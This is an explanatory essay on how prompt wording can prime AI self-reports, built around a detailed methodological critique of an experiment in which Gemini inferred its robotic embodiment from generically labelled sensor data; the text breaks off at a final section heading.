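# Replacing technical terms with generic ones to avoid priming in model self-report experiments

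## How a question can give a model its answer

Researchers who want to know what an AI model can tell about itself often ask it directly. They may ask what kind of thing it is, whether it is in distress, or whether something inside it has just changed. The model's answers are hard to interpret, partly because the wording of a question can supply the answer.

A language model that runs on a wheeled robot could be given sensor data and asked "What are you?" in two ways. The first prompt introduces the data as readings from a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and from encoders, which track the turning of the wheels. The second introduces the same numbers as "proximity to obstacles" and "position". If the model answers "a robot" to the first prompt, it may have worked this out from the numbers, or it may have ignored them and relied on the device names, since few things other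 than robots and self-driving cars carry both devices. The second prompt makes that shortcut harder. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, made this kind of change on a real robot to avoid biasing the model's answer.

The answer in both cases is a self-report, which is a model's statement about what it is, what state it is in or how it behaves. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use the term in nearly the same way. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) use it only for statements about internal states.

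Priming is a shift in the answer caused by the prompt's wording rather than by the thing the question is about. A leading label is a term that reveals the expected answer, as "LiDAR" does in the robot example. Generic substitution replaces a leading label with a broader or plainer expression that should refer to the same thing. A residual cue is anything in the prompt, data format or images that still points to the answer after the substitution. The construct is the property an experiment sets out to measure, which may differ from what its score depends on. For the robot, the construct might be the ability to infer its own body from sensor readings, while the score depends mostly on the word "LiDAR".

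Replacing a term can also change more than the cue it gives the model. Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, discusses a test of social stereotypes in which a model chooses between two words to fill a gap. Models tended to choose the word that is more common in the language, so swapping in a more or less common synonym might change the result even if the meaning stays the same.

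### How much a label is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on the problem. In its odds form, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states it, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With two pieces of evidence, a label and a set of readings, the rule becomes:

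posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for the label × ratio for the readings

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds of "robot" before any evidence are 1:3, a probability of 25%. A technical label multiplies the odds by 12, and the sensor readings multiply them by 2. The last row adds a generic phrase that still hints at the answer, multiplying the odds by 3.

| Prompt | Before the readings | After the readings |
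|---|---|---|
| Technical label (×12) | 4:1, or 80% | 8:1, or 89% |
| No label | 1:3, or 25% | 2:3, or 40% |
| Generic phrase with a residual cue (×3) | 1:1, or 50% | 2:1, or 67% |

The readings doubled the odds in every row, but with the technical label the model was at 80% before it saw any readings. An experimenter who compared only the 89% and 40% in the final column might wrongly conclude that the model in the first row made much better use of its sensors. If the readings had pointed the wrong way and halved the odds, the labelled model would be at 2:1, or 67%, and would still answer "robot". A high score with the label is therefore weak evidence that the model used the readings.

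The calculation assumes that the readings are equally useful with and without the label, which may be false. A model told that eight numbers are laser distances in eight directions can probably do more with them than a model given only the numbers. Removing the label can therefore remove both a hint at the answer and information that helps the model interpret the data.

### When the label is true

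The wording of a question can change people's answers. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) reviews several cases. People asked to guess how tall a basketball player was gave an average of about 79 inches, while people asked to guess how short the player was gave about 69. In interviews about headaches, the question "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" produced an average of 2.2 a week. With "occasionally" in place of "frequently", the average was 0.7.

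Loftus's experiments concern presuppositions, which are what a question assumes to be true. In one, 150 students watched a film of a car accident. Half then answered the question "How fast was Car A going when it ran the stop sign?", and the other half answered a version that mentioned only the car's right turn. A few minutes later, 53% of the first group said they had seen a stop sign, compared with 35% of the second. In another experiment, Loftus used a false presupposition by asking some students how fast a car was going when it passed a barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of them reported having seen one, compared with 2.7% of those whose question didn't mention a barn.

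In a further experiment, Loftus tested whether merely mentioning an object would have the same effect. A week after watching a film, students were asked about objects that had not appeared in it. They falsely answered "yes" 29.2% of the time if earlier questions had presupposed the objects, 15.6% if earlier questions had only asked whether the objects were there, and 8.4% if they had been asked neither kind of question. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so the effect came mainly from presupposing the object.

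The barn question produced errors, and the remedy for it is obvious. The stop sign question is harder to deal with and more like the robot case. The film did show a stop sign, so the leading question made more of the answers correct, but a "yes" from that group is weaker evidence of what the witness saw. Similarly, the robot does carry a LiDAR, so the label is true. This case is harder than ordinary priming because the label is legitimate evidence about what the question asks, and a sensible reasoner should use it.

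The parallel is limited because Loftus explains the results by a change in memory, in which the witness adds the presupposed object to the remembered scene. No such change is needed to explain the answer of a model that reads the label and the question in the same prompt. A follow-up by the psychologist Dodd describes a situation closer to the model's. It singles out presuppositions that may be true but that the listener cannot check, and cites research of the time suggesting that listeners are likely to treat these as fact. A language model usually has no independent way to check what a prompt tells it about its hardware.

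It seems that an experimenter should withhold even a true label if the claim is that the model inferred its nature from data. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ask whether a model with "no prior knowledge of its own embodiment" can recognise itself from sensor data. A prompt containing the word "LiDAR" would already give the model part of that knowledge.

One argument against withholding the label is that it handicaps the system. An engineer who installs a model on a robot would normally tell it which sensors it has, so a test without that information measures a system that few people would build. An example from Comșa and Shanahan shows that this handicap can occur. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In most cases the model replied, wrongly, that it had no such setting. They then told it that it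 was a language model and that sampling temperature was one of its parameters, and asked whether the value was high or low. In their low-setting example, the model correctly estimated "relatively low", but in the first high-setting example it still failed to report the setting accurately. The added information was true and made the question answerable without revealing whether the setting was high or low, whereas "LiDAR" comes close to giving the answer.

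Both positions are defensible, for different claims. A labelled prompt is a fair test of whether a system describes itself correctly in normal use, but a poor test of whether it worked out what it is. Reporting a score from the first test as a result of the second is a mistake.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Even with the label removed, a model may answer "robot" only because it is inclined to give that answer. Signal detection theory, a framework for judgments under uncertainty, separates this inclination from a real ability to tell cases apart. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a simple example. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and has to say whether each was in the original set. The participant says "yes" every time and scores 100%. This score could reflect an excellent memory, but it could equally reflect no memory at all and a habit of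 saying "yes". The experimenter can distinguish the two only by mixing in faces that the participant has never seen.

Sensitivity is how well a model's answers separate cases where the answer is true from cases where it is false. Response bias is a tendency to give one answer whether or not it is true. Measuring them requires a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. In the robot example, the hit rate is the share of trials with a robot on which the model answers "robot", and the false-alarm rate is the share of trials without a robot on which it gives the same answer. The trials without a robot might use data from a person walking with a LiDAR scanner in a backpack, so that the label stays true but the answer "robot" is false.

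The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of zero means the answers do not separate the two kinds of case at all. Wixted shows why the percentage of correct answers cannot replace d′. A participant with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% is correct 84% of the time overall, while one with rates of 98% and 50% is correct 74% of the time. Both have a d′ of about 2, and the second scores lower only because they say "yes" more readily.

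Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that a difference in hit rate between two conditions could come from a change in sensitivity, bias or both. The rates below, also invented, show how much this matters for a leading label.

| Prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Label, if it shifts only the bias | 90% | 60% | 1.0 |
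| Label, if it also drowns out the readings | 90% | 85% | 0.2 |
| Label, if it helps the model use the readings | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |

An experimenter who tests only on a robot sees just the hit rates, which are the same in the last three rows. To tell those rows apart, the experimenter has to test both wordings on both kinds of case. Wording can affect bias alone. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt given in the instructions changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

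Language models can also show pure response bias. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight models on some runs but not on others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. The unaltered (sham) runs provide the false-alarm rate, so a model gets no credit for always reporting a change. None of the eight models did better than chance, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial eligible for scoring.

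### Making self-reports usable as evidence

In 2023, Perez and Long brought many of these concerns together when they considered whether AI systems have states that matter morally, such as pain or desires. The main way to find this out about people is to ask them. Perez and Long considered the answers of existing language models nearly worthless for this purpose, because a model can say "I am in pain" by imitating human text or because people rewarded such statements during its training. Pikuliak adds that language models are even more prone than people to give the answer that seems to suit the prompt, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics.

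Perez and Long propose training models on questions about themselves that have known answers, such as which kinds of input they accept or how accurate they are on a given topic. They hope models will learn to consult their own internal states and will keep doing so when asked questions whose answers nobody can check. To test the result, they suggest asking leading questions in opposite directions, such as "You're conscious, right?" and "You're not conscious, right?" A model that agrees with both shows a bias towards agreement. Trivial rewording should not change a model's answers either. If a model denies that it can feel pain but affirms that it is "able to" feel pain, its self-reports are less credible. Consistency is a weak check, though, because a model with a fixed habit of saying "no" would pass easily.

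They also consider the much more drastic step of filtering terms such as "consciousness" and "feel" out of the training data. They argue that if a model then described such states in roundabout terms, this could be strong evidence. But the model might also lose the ability to discuss the subject coherently, and they hold that a self-report means little unless the model has a basic grasp of the terms in the question. The same condition applies to generic substitution in a prompt, where a phrase can become so general that the model no longer understands what it refers to.

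Their most useful idea for this problem is a comparison with a control model. One model trains on questions about itself and on ordinary factual questions. The control trains on the same factual questions, with the questions about itself replaced by close copies that require no self-knowledge. For example, "What is your average accuracy?" becomes "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" The ratio between the two models' tendencies to report a given state estimates what self-knowledge added. In the same way, dividing the robot example's odds with the readings (8:1) by its odds without them (4:1) gives 2, the true strength of the readings as evidence, without removing the label.

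In practice, a strong label makes the difference hard to detect. If the label multiplied the odds by 300 instead of 12, the same readings would move the probability only from 99.0% to 99.5%, and an experimenter would need a great many trials to detect so small a change. This is a practical reason to substitute a generic term even where a control is available.

Later findings on self-reports are mixed. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can detect concepts that experimenters have added to their internal activations, and that fine-tuned models can report on their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that self-reports were largely generic.

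## The robot that was asked what it was

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether a language model connected to a robot could work out what it was from sensor data alone. They posted the study in May 2025 and later revised it. Dellibarda Varela's master's thesis, *Embodied Artificial Cognition* (September 2025), describes the same experiment at greater length and includes the full prompt.

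### The robot and its data

The robot was a Mecabot Pro, a four-wheeled research robot from the Australian company Roboworks. It is about 54 cm long, 58 cm wide and 23 cm high, and it can move in any direction without turning first. It drove around a robotics laboratory for three and a half minutes under the control of conventional navigation software. The language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the robot's data over Google's programming interface and only had to interpret it.

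The robot had four kinds of sensor. Wheel encoders gave its position, speed and orientation, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measured its acceleration. It also had a LiDAR on top and an RGB-D camera, which records colour and depth, but the researchers discarded the depth data. They also reduced the 529 distances in each LiDAR scan to eight by keeping only the distance to the nearest obstacle in each 45-degree sector.

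Each step of the experiment went as follows:

1. Software combined sensor readings from the same moment into one data record, with all numbers cut to one decimal place.
2. Gemini received this record, a fixed set of instructions and a summary of its previous answers.
3. Gemini gave four answers: its dimensions, its type of movement, the type of individual it was, and a description of what it saw.
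4. These answers became the summary for the next step.
5. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric, gave each answer a score from 0 to 5. The judge was also Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The run produced 657 records, but at the stated sampling rate of one record per second, a run of three and a half minutes should produce only 210.

The running summary matters because the study tries to keep the word "robot" away from the model. Once the model has answered "robot", the summary carries that word into the next prompt. From then on, the model reads the kind of label the researchers removed, although the model itself supplied it. The instructions also required the model to give the summary and the new data equal weight.

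### What replaced the sensor names

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues replaced five technical terms to avoid "biasing the model's self-identification process". In the thesis, Dellibarda Varela adds that the prompt avoided any term that might suggest a robotic identity, so that the model would have to rely on the sensor data.

| Technical term | Replacement | What the replacement keeps | What it drops |
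|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors (measuring devices) | "Sources of information" | Data arrive through several channels | The channels are measuring devices |
| Encoders (devices that track turning wheels) | "Position, linear velocity and orientation" | The quantities calculated from the turning | The wheels |
| LiDAR (a laser distance scanner) | "Proximity to obstacles" | Distances to nearby objects | The laser and the scanner |
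| IMU (a unit that measures motion) | "Linear acceleration" | The acceleration figures | How the unit measures acceleration |
| RGB-D camera (a colour and depth camera) | "Image" | The colour picture | The camera and its depth sensing |

Four of the five replacements name what a device measures without naming the device. The exception is "sources of information", which is a broader term for the thing it replaces. Leaving out the device seems sensible, because interpreting the numbers requires knowing what they mean but not what produced them. Unlike wheel encoders, a position, a speed and nearby obstacles are things an animal also has.

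The prompt also explained the data in plain words. It listed the units for position and speed, and described the eight distances as metres to the nearest body in each of eight regions around the model.

Replacing "IMU" with a generic term may have removed useful information, however. An accelerometer at rest on the floor normally reads about 9.8 m/s² upwards, because it registers the force holding it up against gravity. Someone who knows that the figure comes from an IMU can allow for this, but someone who sees only "linear acceleration" might conclude that the object is accelerating upwards. The model later made a mistake of this kind.

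All the reported tests used the generic wording. Without a run that used the technical names, the results can't show how much difference the wording made. Such a run would not have cost much, since the thesis budget lists about €48 for Gemini usage.

### The new being, the ban on "unknown" and the blue whale

The prompt opened with "You are a new existing being in a dynamic environment" and gave the model the objective of finding out what it was. Dellibarda Varela calls this language deliberately non-specific, but it isn't quite neutral, since people mostly use "being" for living things. If anything, the opening should have pushed the model towards calling itself an animal or a person, although other clues in the prompt suggested a machine.

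The model was not allowed to answer "unknown", however little data it had, and had to give an estimate each time and refine it later. Dellibarda Varela argues that a model with that option could cite the lack of data and not attempt an inference. That is a fair concern, but the rule makes a guess look the same as a conclusion. At the first step, the model had to name a type of individual from a single record with no history. Asking for a confidence rating with each answer would still have required an inference and would have shown which answers were guesses.

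The prompt also contained an example answer describing a blue whale measuring 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 m that was flying and could see a red car parked on the street. The example showed the model the required format, and its absurd content served as a decoy. If the model had called itself a whale or reported a red car, the researchers would have known it was copying from the prompt. Dellibarda Varela reports that no trace of the example appeared in any test, and takes this as a sign that the model resisted misleading suggestions.

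The result offers some reassurance against crude copying, but little evidence about the effect of sensor names. A tiny flying whale conflicts with the sensor data and with basic facts about whales, so the model has good reason to ignore it. The word "LiDAR" is accurate and fits the data, so a model that rejected every absurd example could still use that word to infer that it was a robot. A plausible but false example, such as a security guard on patrol, would have been a more demanding test of suggestibility.

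Parts of the example were also not absurd at all. Its dimensions would suit a small robot, and the model's own estimates were not far from them:

| | Length | Height | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 54 cm | 23 cm | 58 cm |
| The example in the prompt | 40 cm | 30 cm | 45 cm |
| Model's average estimate | 24 cm | 34 cm | 34 cm |
| Average estimate without encoder data | 50 cm | 60 cm | 40 cm |

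With all the data available, the average estimate was closer to the example's values than to the robot's actual values on all three measures. This is weak evidence that the example influenced the model, because a model that identifies itself as a small indoor robot will give small estimates anyway, and without the encoder data the height estimate rose to twice the figure in the example. But the fact that no answer mentioned whales doesn't show that the example had no effect.

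### What the model answered

The researchers ran 141 trials under the same conditions, and the thesis presents one of them in detail as representative. The average scores in that trial were 3.27 out of 5 for identity, 3.14 for dimensions, 3.37 for movement and 2.59 for surroundings. On the identity scale, a 3 meant the model had called itself a robot, a 4 required relevant details such as wheels or indoor use, and a 5 required the name of the exact model, Mecabot Pro.

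In its first answer, the model called itself a "static sensing unit", which scored 0. The identity score soon rose to around 4 and stayed there. At step 559, the model described itself as a "mobile indoor robot designed for autonomous navigation" and mentioned its proximity sensors. The prompt had given it only "proximity to obstacles", so the model had inferred a type of device from the generic phrase.

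Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that the model combined its data over time into a better description of itself. This is partly convincing, because a single record contains little evidence of a journey. "Static" was therefore a reasonable first guess, and later records gave the model grounds to correct it.

However, Gemini's first answer already described a machine. The score rose from 0 to 4 as Gemini moved from one kind of device to another, and the data it gathered after the first answer cannot explain why it thought of a device to begin with. The first record may have been enough to suggest one, the rest of the prompt may have hinted at it, or Gemini may be inclined to describe itself as a machine whatever data it receives.

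The experiment cannot rule out this last possibility because the data always came from a robot, so it gave a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. The researchers repeated the tests with a human operator steering the robot and got very similar results, but "robot" was still the right answer.

The 657 answers are also much weaker evidence than 657 separate tests would be. Each answer depended on the one before it, so a good or bad idea early in the run could affect hundreds of later scores.

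### Removing one source at a time

The researchers then ran ablation tests, in which an experimenter removes one part of a system to see what changes. They withheld one source of data at a time and deleted its description from the prompt. The average scores were as follows:

| Data withheld | Identity | Dimensions | Movement | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 3.14 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
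| Images | 1.66 | 3.59 | 3.04 | (no image to describe) |
| Encoder data (odometry) | 3.78 | 3.98 | 3.19 | 2.56 |
| IMU data | 3.59 | 3.99 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| LiDAR data | 2.84 | 3.96 | 2.78 | 2.64 |

Removing the images had by far the largest effect on identity. Without them, the model often called itself an "autonomous inspection drone" and described its movement as flight. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer seeing the floor, which left it with no visual confirmation that it was on the ground.

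The prompt's wording may have contributed to the mistake. In one answer from this test, the model cited an upward acceleration of 10.2 m/s² and concluded that it was probably jumping or flying. An accelerometer gives a similar reading at rest because of gravity, and the model might have recognised this if the prompt had not replaced the device name, IMU. The example answer in the prompt may also have led the model towards flight, since it gave "flying" as the type of movement. However, the whale and the red car never appeared in the model's answers. None of the reported tests can separate these explanations.

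Without images, the model still identified itself as a machine. The images seem to have helped it identify which kind. They showed a robotics laboratory, which may itself have suggested a robot.

The identity score rose to 3.78 without the encoder data and to 3.59 without the IMU data. The score for dimensions rose in every ablation test. Dellibarda Varela suggests that the model worked better with less data. This may be right, but the comparison appears to rest on one reported run per condition, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance. The scores are also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Without encoder data, the score for dimensions rose from 3.14 to 3.98, even though the average estimate of the robot's height was off by 166%, compared with 51% in the full run.

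The LiDAR result is the most relevant to the choice of words. Removing the distances lowered the identity score only from 3.27 to 2.84, so the distances seem to have contributed fairly little to the answer, probably less than the name "LiDAR" would have.

The researchers also changed the model's memory. Without the summary of past answers, scores jumped between 0 and 5 and did not improve over time. When the researchers replaced the summary with a complete copy of the model's earlier answers and measurements, its first answer about its identity stayed the same for more than 600 steps, regardless of new data. In one of these runs, that answer was "living being (human)", the only time in the study that the model identified itself as a person.

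Dellibarda Varela concludes that memory is essential for coherent answers but must be short and well organised. The answer "human" also shows how strongly the model's own earlier words could influence it, even when its sensor data contradicted them. The steady scores of around 4 in the main run may therefore be partly due to the summary repeating "robot", as well as to the data confirming it.

The researchers also fitted a structural equation model, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. They found that identity scores depended mainly on the scores for dimensions and on a combined measure of memory and sensor data. This analysis does not measure the effect of wording, because the wording did not vary.

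### From self-awareness to self-recognition

In the thesis, Dellibarda Varela concludes that multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text, "exhibit emergent Self-Awareness" when they have adequate information about the world and themselves. The thesis compares the system with the five levels of self-awareness that the psychologist Rochat describes in early childhood. It concludes that the system reached the first four levels, though it only partly achieved the third (identification), and equates this with the self-awareness of a child at least four years old. It also draws parallels between the statistical model and the brain networks involved in human self-awareness.

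Dellibarda Varela and colleagues make a more modest claim in the revised paper, which dates from after March 2026. They now write of "self-recognition", which they define as the ability to maintain an internal representation of one's own body within the environment, and treat it as a foundation from which self-awareness may eventually emerge. They acknowledge that rating scales like theirs "do not demonstrate the construct itself", and describe the score for surroundings as a measure of how well the model understood a scene. They still conclude that multimodal models "open the door to artificial selfhood".

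The main run and its average scores are the same in the thesis and the revised paper, so only the interpretation changed. The new term, "self-recognition", is an improvement because it is closer to what the experiment measured, but it may still claim too much. Gemini was not inside the robot, and "a mobile robot" is the correct answer only if "you" means the machine that collected the data. An engineer who read the same records could conclude that they came from a mobile robot without recognising anything about themselves. The experiment most clearly shows that Gemini could identify the type of machine behind the data, with help from the prompt and its own earlier answers.

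As a next step, the thesis suggests the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) describes a test of this kind for AI agents, which have to use a mirror to infer a hidden feature of their own body and then act on it. The test also records whether an agent consulted the mirror, to catch those that reach the right answer by a shortcut.

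## Clues that stayed in the robot's prompt and in its scoring

Gemini's first answer, "static sensing unit", already described a device, and the prompt's wording may partly explain why. Dellibarda Varela's thesis includes the full prompt and the judge model's rubrics in an appendix.

The substitution kept the words "robot", "sensor", "LiDAR", "encoder" and "IMU" out of the printed prompt. But many of the prompt's several hundred words still suit a machine better than an animal or a person.

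### Cues in the instructions and pictures

The table lists the main remaining clues. Nobody has measured their strength, so the ratings rest on judgements about where such language and data normally occur.

| Residual cue | How strongly it points to a machine | What else it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| A "camera" on top of "your physical structure" | Strongly | A person with a helmet camera |
| Orientation as a quaternion (four numbers that describe a direction in 3D) | Strongly | A video game character |
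| Distances to the nearest body in eight directions | Fairly strongly | An animal that uses echolocation, at a stretch |
| "Autonomous entity" | Fairly strongly | A person or an animal |
| Sources of information that are "activated at different times" | Moderately | An animal, in very odd wording |
| The ability to "analyze visual data" | Moderately | A person, in technical language |
| Pictures of a robotics laboratory | Moderately | Someone who works there |
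| A reply in JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs | Weakly | Almost any task that a program gives a language model |
| Metres and metres per second | Weakly | Anything that someone has measured |

The most obvious clue left in the prompt is the word "camera". Dellibarda Varela's list of substitutions replaces "RGB-D camera" with "image", but the printed prompt still mentions a camera twice. One mention introduces a warning that the people and objects in the picture are not the model itself. Without that warning, the model might have mistaken a person in the picture for itself. A phrase such as "a picture of what is in front of you" would have introduced the warning just as well, with less of a hint.

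"Physical structure" is harder to replace. "Body" is the natural alternative, but it suggests a living thing, as "being", "individual" and "past thoughts" already do elsewhere in the prompt. The prompt therefore contained hints of both a machine and a living thing, and a neutral version may not exist.

Some of the prompt's language also appeared in the model's answers. For example, the model used the word "autonomous" both when it called itself a drone and when it called itself a robot. This is weak evidence of priming, because people often describe robots in these terms anyway.

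Unlike the other cues, the pictures were data the model was meant to use. They may also have revealed less than one would expect. At step 559, the model identified its location as "a gym or warehouse" rather than a robotics laboratory, although a warehouse is also a likely place for a mobile robot.

The JSON reply suggests that a program will read the answer, which might remind Gemini that it is an AI model, but it gives no hint that the robot has wheels.

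Several modest cues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the camera multiplies the odds of "robot" by 4, the quaternion by 3, and the word "autonomous" and the eight distances by 2 each. If the cues were independent, they would together multiply the odds by 48, compared with 12 for the technical label in the earlier example. Prior odds of 1:3 would become 16:1, or 94%, before the model had used any readings. The real combined effect would be smaller because the cues overlap. For example, the quaternion adds less evidence once the camera is known.

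The prompt may also have contained an even stronger cue. In the methods chapter, Dellibarda Varela describes the prompt as asking the model to determine its identity, "e.g., robot, animal or human". The printed prompt contains no such list. The examples may only have been an explanation for readers of the thesis, but if any version of the prompt included them, it gave the model the right answer as one of three options.

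### Replacements that are also robotics terms

The Mecabot runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework for robot software, and some of the generic replacements match ROS's own terms. *sensor_msgs/Imu Message* defines the format ROS programs use to share data from an IMU. Its main fields include "linear_acceleration" and "orientation", which is a quaternion. The researchers replaced "IMU" with "linear acceleration", the name that robot programmers already use for the same data.

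The prompt's entry for position has a similar origin. It groups position, orientation and linear velocity, much like ROS's *Odometry* message, which combines estimates of a robot's position, orientation and velocity. Each term is ordinary physics, but the combination is typical of robot software. Gemini's training data probably included plenty of such code, so the model could have recognised the pattern without any device names.

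A reader who doesn't recognise the pattern may take "linear acceleration" literally, as the model without images did when it interpreted 10.2 m/s² as flight. Open Robotics' *Conventions for IMU Sensor Drivers* specifies that this figure should include gravity. If the sensor followed that convention and was well calibrated, the robot was accelerating upward at only about 0.4 m/s², which a bump in the floor might cause.

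The phrase "linear acceleration" therefore hinted at the device to readers who knew the jargon and misled those who didn't. Adding "including the effect of gravity" would have prevented the misunderstanding without naming the device.

### Field names in the data

Three of the five fields in each data record were named "odometry" (a running estimate of a vehicle's own position and movement), "IMU" and "scan". If the model saw these names, they undid much of the substitution.

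Dellibarda Varela's description doesn't make clear whether the language model saw the record's field names. The methods chapter presents the record, including its field names, as the model's input. But the printed prompt has a separate slot for each quantity, with a generic phrase in front of it. It seems more likely that a program took only the values from the record, since the slots would have little use if the model also received the whole record. Only the code that assembled each request could confirm this.

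### The model's own words as a cue

The running summary put the model's own word "robot" into the next prompt, adding a cue that editing the instructions could not remove. This is self-priming, in which a model's earlier words shift its later answers.

In the test without images, at step 291, the model took the acceleration of 10.2 m/s² as a sign of flight and wrote that this "strengthens my previous assessment", which had already allowed for some "potential aerial capability". But the reading was hardly new evidence, because gravity produces roughly the same figure in every record. The model could therefore count the same misunderstanding again at each step. If it treated each reading as favouring flight by only 1.1 to 1, fifty readings would multiply the odds of flight by about 117.

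The instruction to give the summary and the new data equal weight would not have caused this by itself. If the model had judged each record separately and then averaged the result with its summary, the weight of its first answer would have halved at each step, falling to about 0.1% after ten. But the model read the summary and the record together, so the summary could also affect how it interpreted the record.

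When the researchers removed the summary, the scores for identity, dimensions and movement swung widely, while those for surroundings stayed much the same. The steady identity scores in the main run therefore depended on the summary. This doesn't prove that self-priming produced them, because the summary carried forward both evidence, such as the robot's change of position, and the model's conclusion about what it was. A summary limited to measurements would have kept the evidence without repeating the conclusion.

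The answers without memory are also the study's closest equivalent to independent trials, since each depended only on the prompt and one record. The share of these answers that named a robot would show how often the prompt and a single record were enough to produce that answer. Dellibarda Varela describes the swings in the scores but doesn't report that share.

The clearest case of self-priming is the run in which the model had its complete history and kept calling itself human. Dellibarda Varela says the history was so long that the model ignored its new data. By the end, the prompt would have contained hundreds of copies of the answer "living being (human)".

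The same run is also good evidence that the prompt did not make "machine" the only possible answer. At the first step the model had no history, so it answered from the instructions and one record, and it concluded that it was a person. It may have based the phrase "living being" on the prompt's opening, which called it a "new existing being". But this was the only such answer in a study of at least 141 trials, so something in the wording, the data or Gemini's own tendencies very consistently led it to answers other than "human".

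### Wrong body, still a machine

The test without images helps separate two parts of the answer, whether the model is a machine and which kind of machine it is. When the model described itself as a drone, it named the wrong kind of machine, but still a machine.

This test changed the wording as well as the data, since deleting the description of the images probably also removed the sentence about a camera on a physical structure. If so, the model chose a machine without the images or the strongest verbal cue. The quaternion should also have disappeared with the encoder data, but the model still identified itself as a mobile robot.

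These cues may still have had an effect. When several cues point to the same answer, removing one may not change the answer, even if that cue contributed, because the others may be enough. In every ablation test, "autonomous entity" and several other cues could remain.

The pattern would appear if the wording suggested a machine and the data filled in the details. It would also appear if the numbers themselves suggested a machine, since animals do not normally produce a stream of exact speeds and distances. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

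### Rubrics that use the withheld words

The judge model scored the answers against rubrics that contain the technical vocabulary the researchers had removed from the prompt. The rubrics give one or more example answers for each score. The table shows which terms in some of the high-scoring examples were missing from the model's prompt.

| Rubric | Score | Terms in the example that the prompt did not contain |
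|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4 | Sensors, LiDAR, encoders |
| Identity | 5 | Mecabot Pro, Roboworks, the experiment's documentation |
| Movement | 4 | LiDAR, encoder |
| Movement | 5 | Odometry, encoder, IMU, LiDAR |
| Surroundings | 5 | RGB-D camera, Mecabot Pro |
| Dimensions | 5 | None |

A model given only the phrase "proximity to obstacles" is unlikely to write "LiDAR". Even if it describes its movement as accurately as a model that repeats device names, it might score lower because its wording is less like the example's.

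The effect on the identity scores was probably small, since the model reached about 4 without the withheld names. A 5 was practically impossible with any wording, because sensor data do not contain a product's name. The average of 3.27 therefore looks better against a realistic maximum of 4.

Movement scores may have been lowered more. Level 5 requires explicit references to sensor data, and the examples at levels 4 and 5 rely heavily on device names. A careful judge would accept "according to my acceleration data" as a substitute, but the rubric has no instruction to do so. Nobody knows how much this lowered the movement average of 3.37.

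The rubric may also have rewarded the model for sounding like a robot. At step 636, the model described its movement as "slight positional adjustments to maintain balance" and mentioned obstacle-avoidance protocols. Dellibarda Varela considers this an example of robust inference about motion. But the answer gives no direction or speed, and a four-wheeled robot doesn't need to balance.

This could help explain a result that Dellibarda Varela calls "somewhat counterintuitive". In the structural equation model, identity strongly influenced movement scores, but movement had almost no influence on identity. Dellibarda Varela concludes that the system must establish what it is before it can work out how it moves. However, the movement rubric's highest level rewards answers that relate movement to the model's "objective as a mobile robot". A model that already calls itself a robot can write such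 an answer more easily, whether or not it understands its movement any better.

The rubric for surroundings conflicts with the prompt. According to the prompt, nothing in the picture is the model itself, but the rubric's example of an answer that scores 5 describes "my Mecabot Pro robotic structure" as visible in the foreground. A model that followed its instructions could hardly give that answer. This may be one reason surroundings had the lowest average score in the main run.

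The dimensions rubric avoids the vocabulary problem but would reward a model for copying the whale's measurements from the prompt. Each is within about a third of the robot's true measurement, and the rubric's example of an answer that scores 4 includes a height of 0.7 m for a robot less than 0.23 m tall. A model that copied the whale's measurements would probably have scored at least 4, above the actual average of 3.14.

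### A judge that knew the answer

The judge received the correct answer, which it needed to grade factual accuracy. This included the robot's model name, its four wheels and its sensors. But knowing the answer may also lead a judge to score a vague description too highly because it happens to fit a robot. The judge's instructions also omitted the fact that the researchers had withheld the sensor names, so it had no basis for adjusting its scores for their absence.

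The judge had to return a single whole number with no explanation, so its scores are hard to check. Dellibarda Varela cites research in which advanced models such as GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but reports no comparison between Gemini's scores and those of humans in this experiment.

At least one score seems not to fit the rubric. "Static sensing unit" received a 0, the score for no identification or one as wrong as "I am a plant". It seems much closer to "I am a complex machine", which the rubric gives as an example of a 2. If the judge had given it a 2, the rise in the identity score to about 4 would have been half as large.

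The 0 also doesn't show whether an answer describes a device or a person, which is the distinction that matters most for priming. Under this rubric, "human" would presumably score 0 too. To find out whether the wording suggested a machine, an experimenter would have to count each kind of answer instead of relying on the average score.

### The missing comparison

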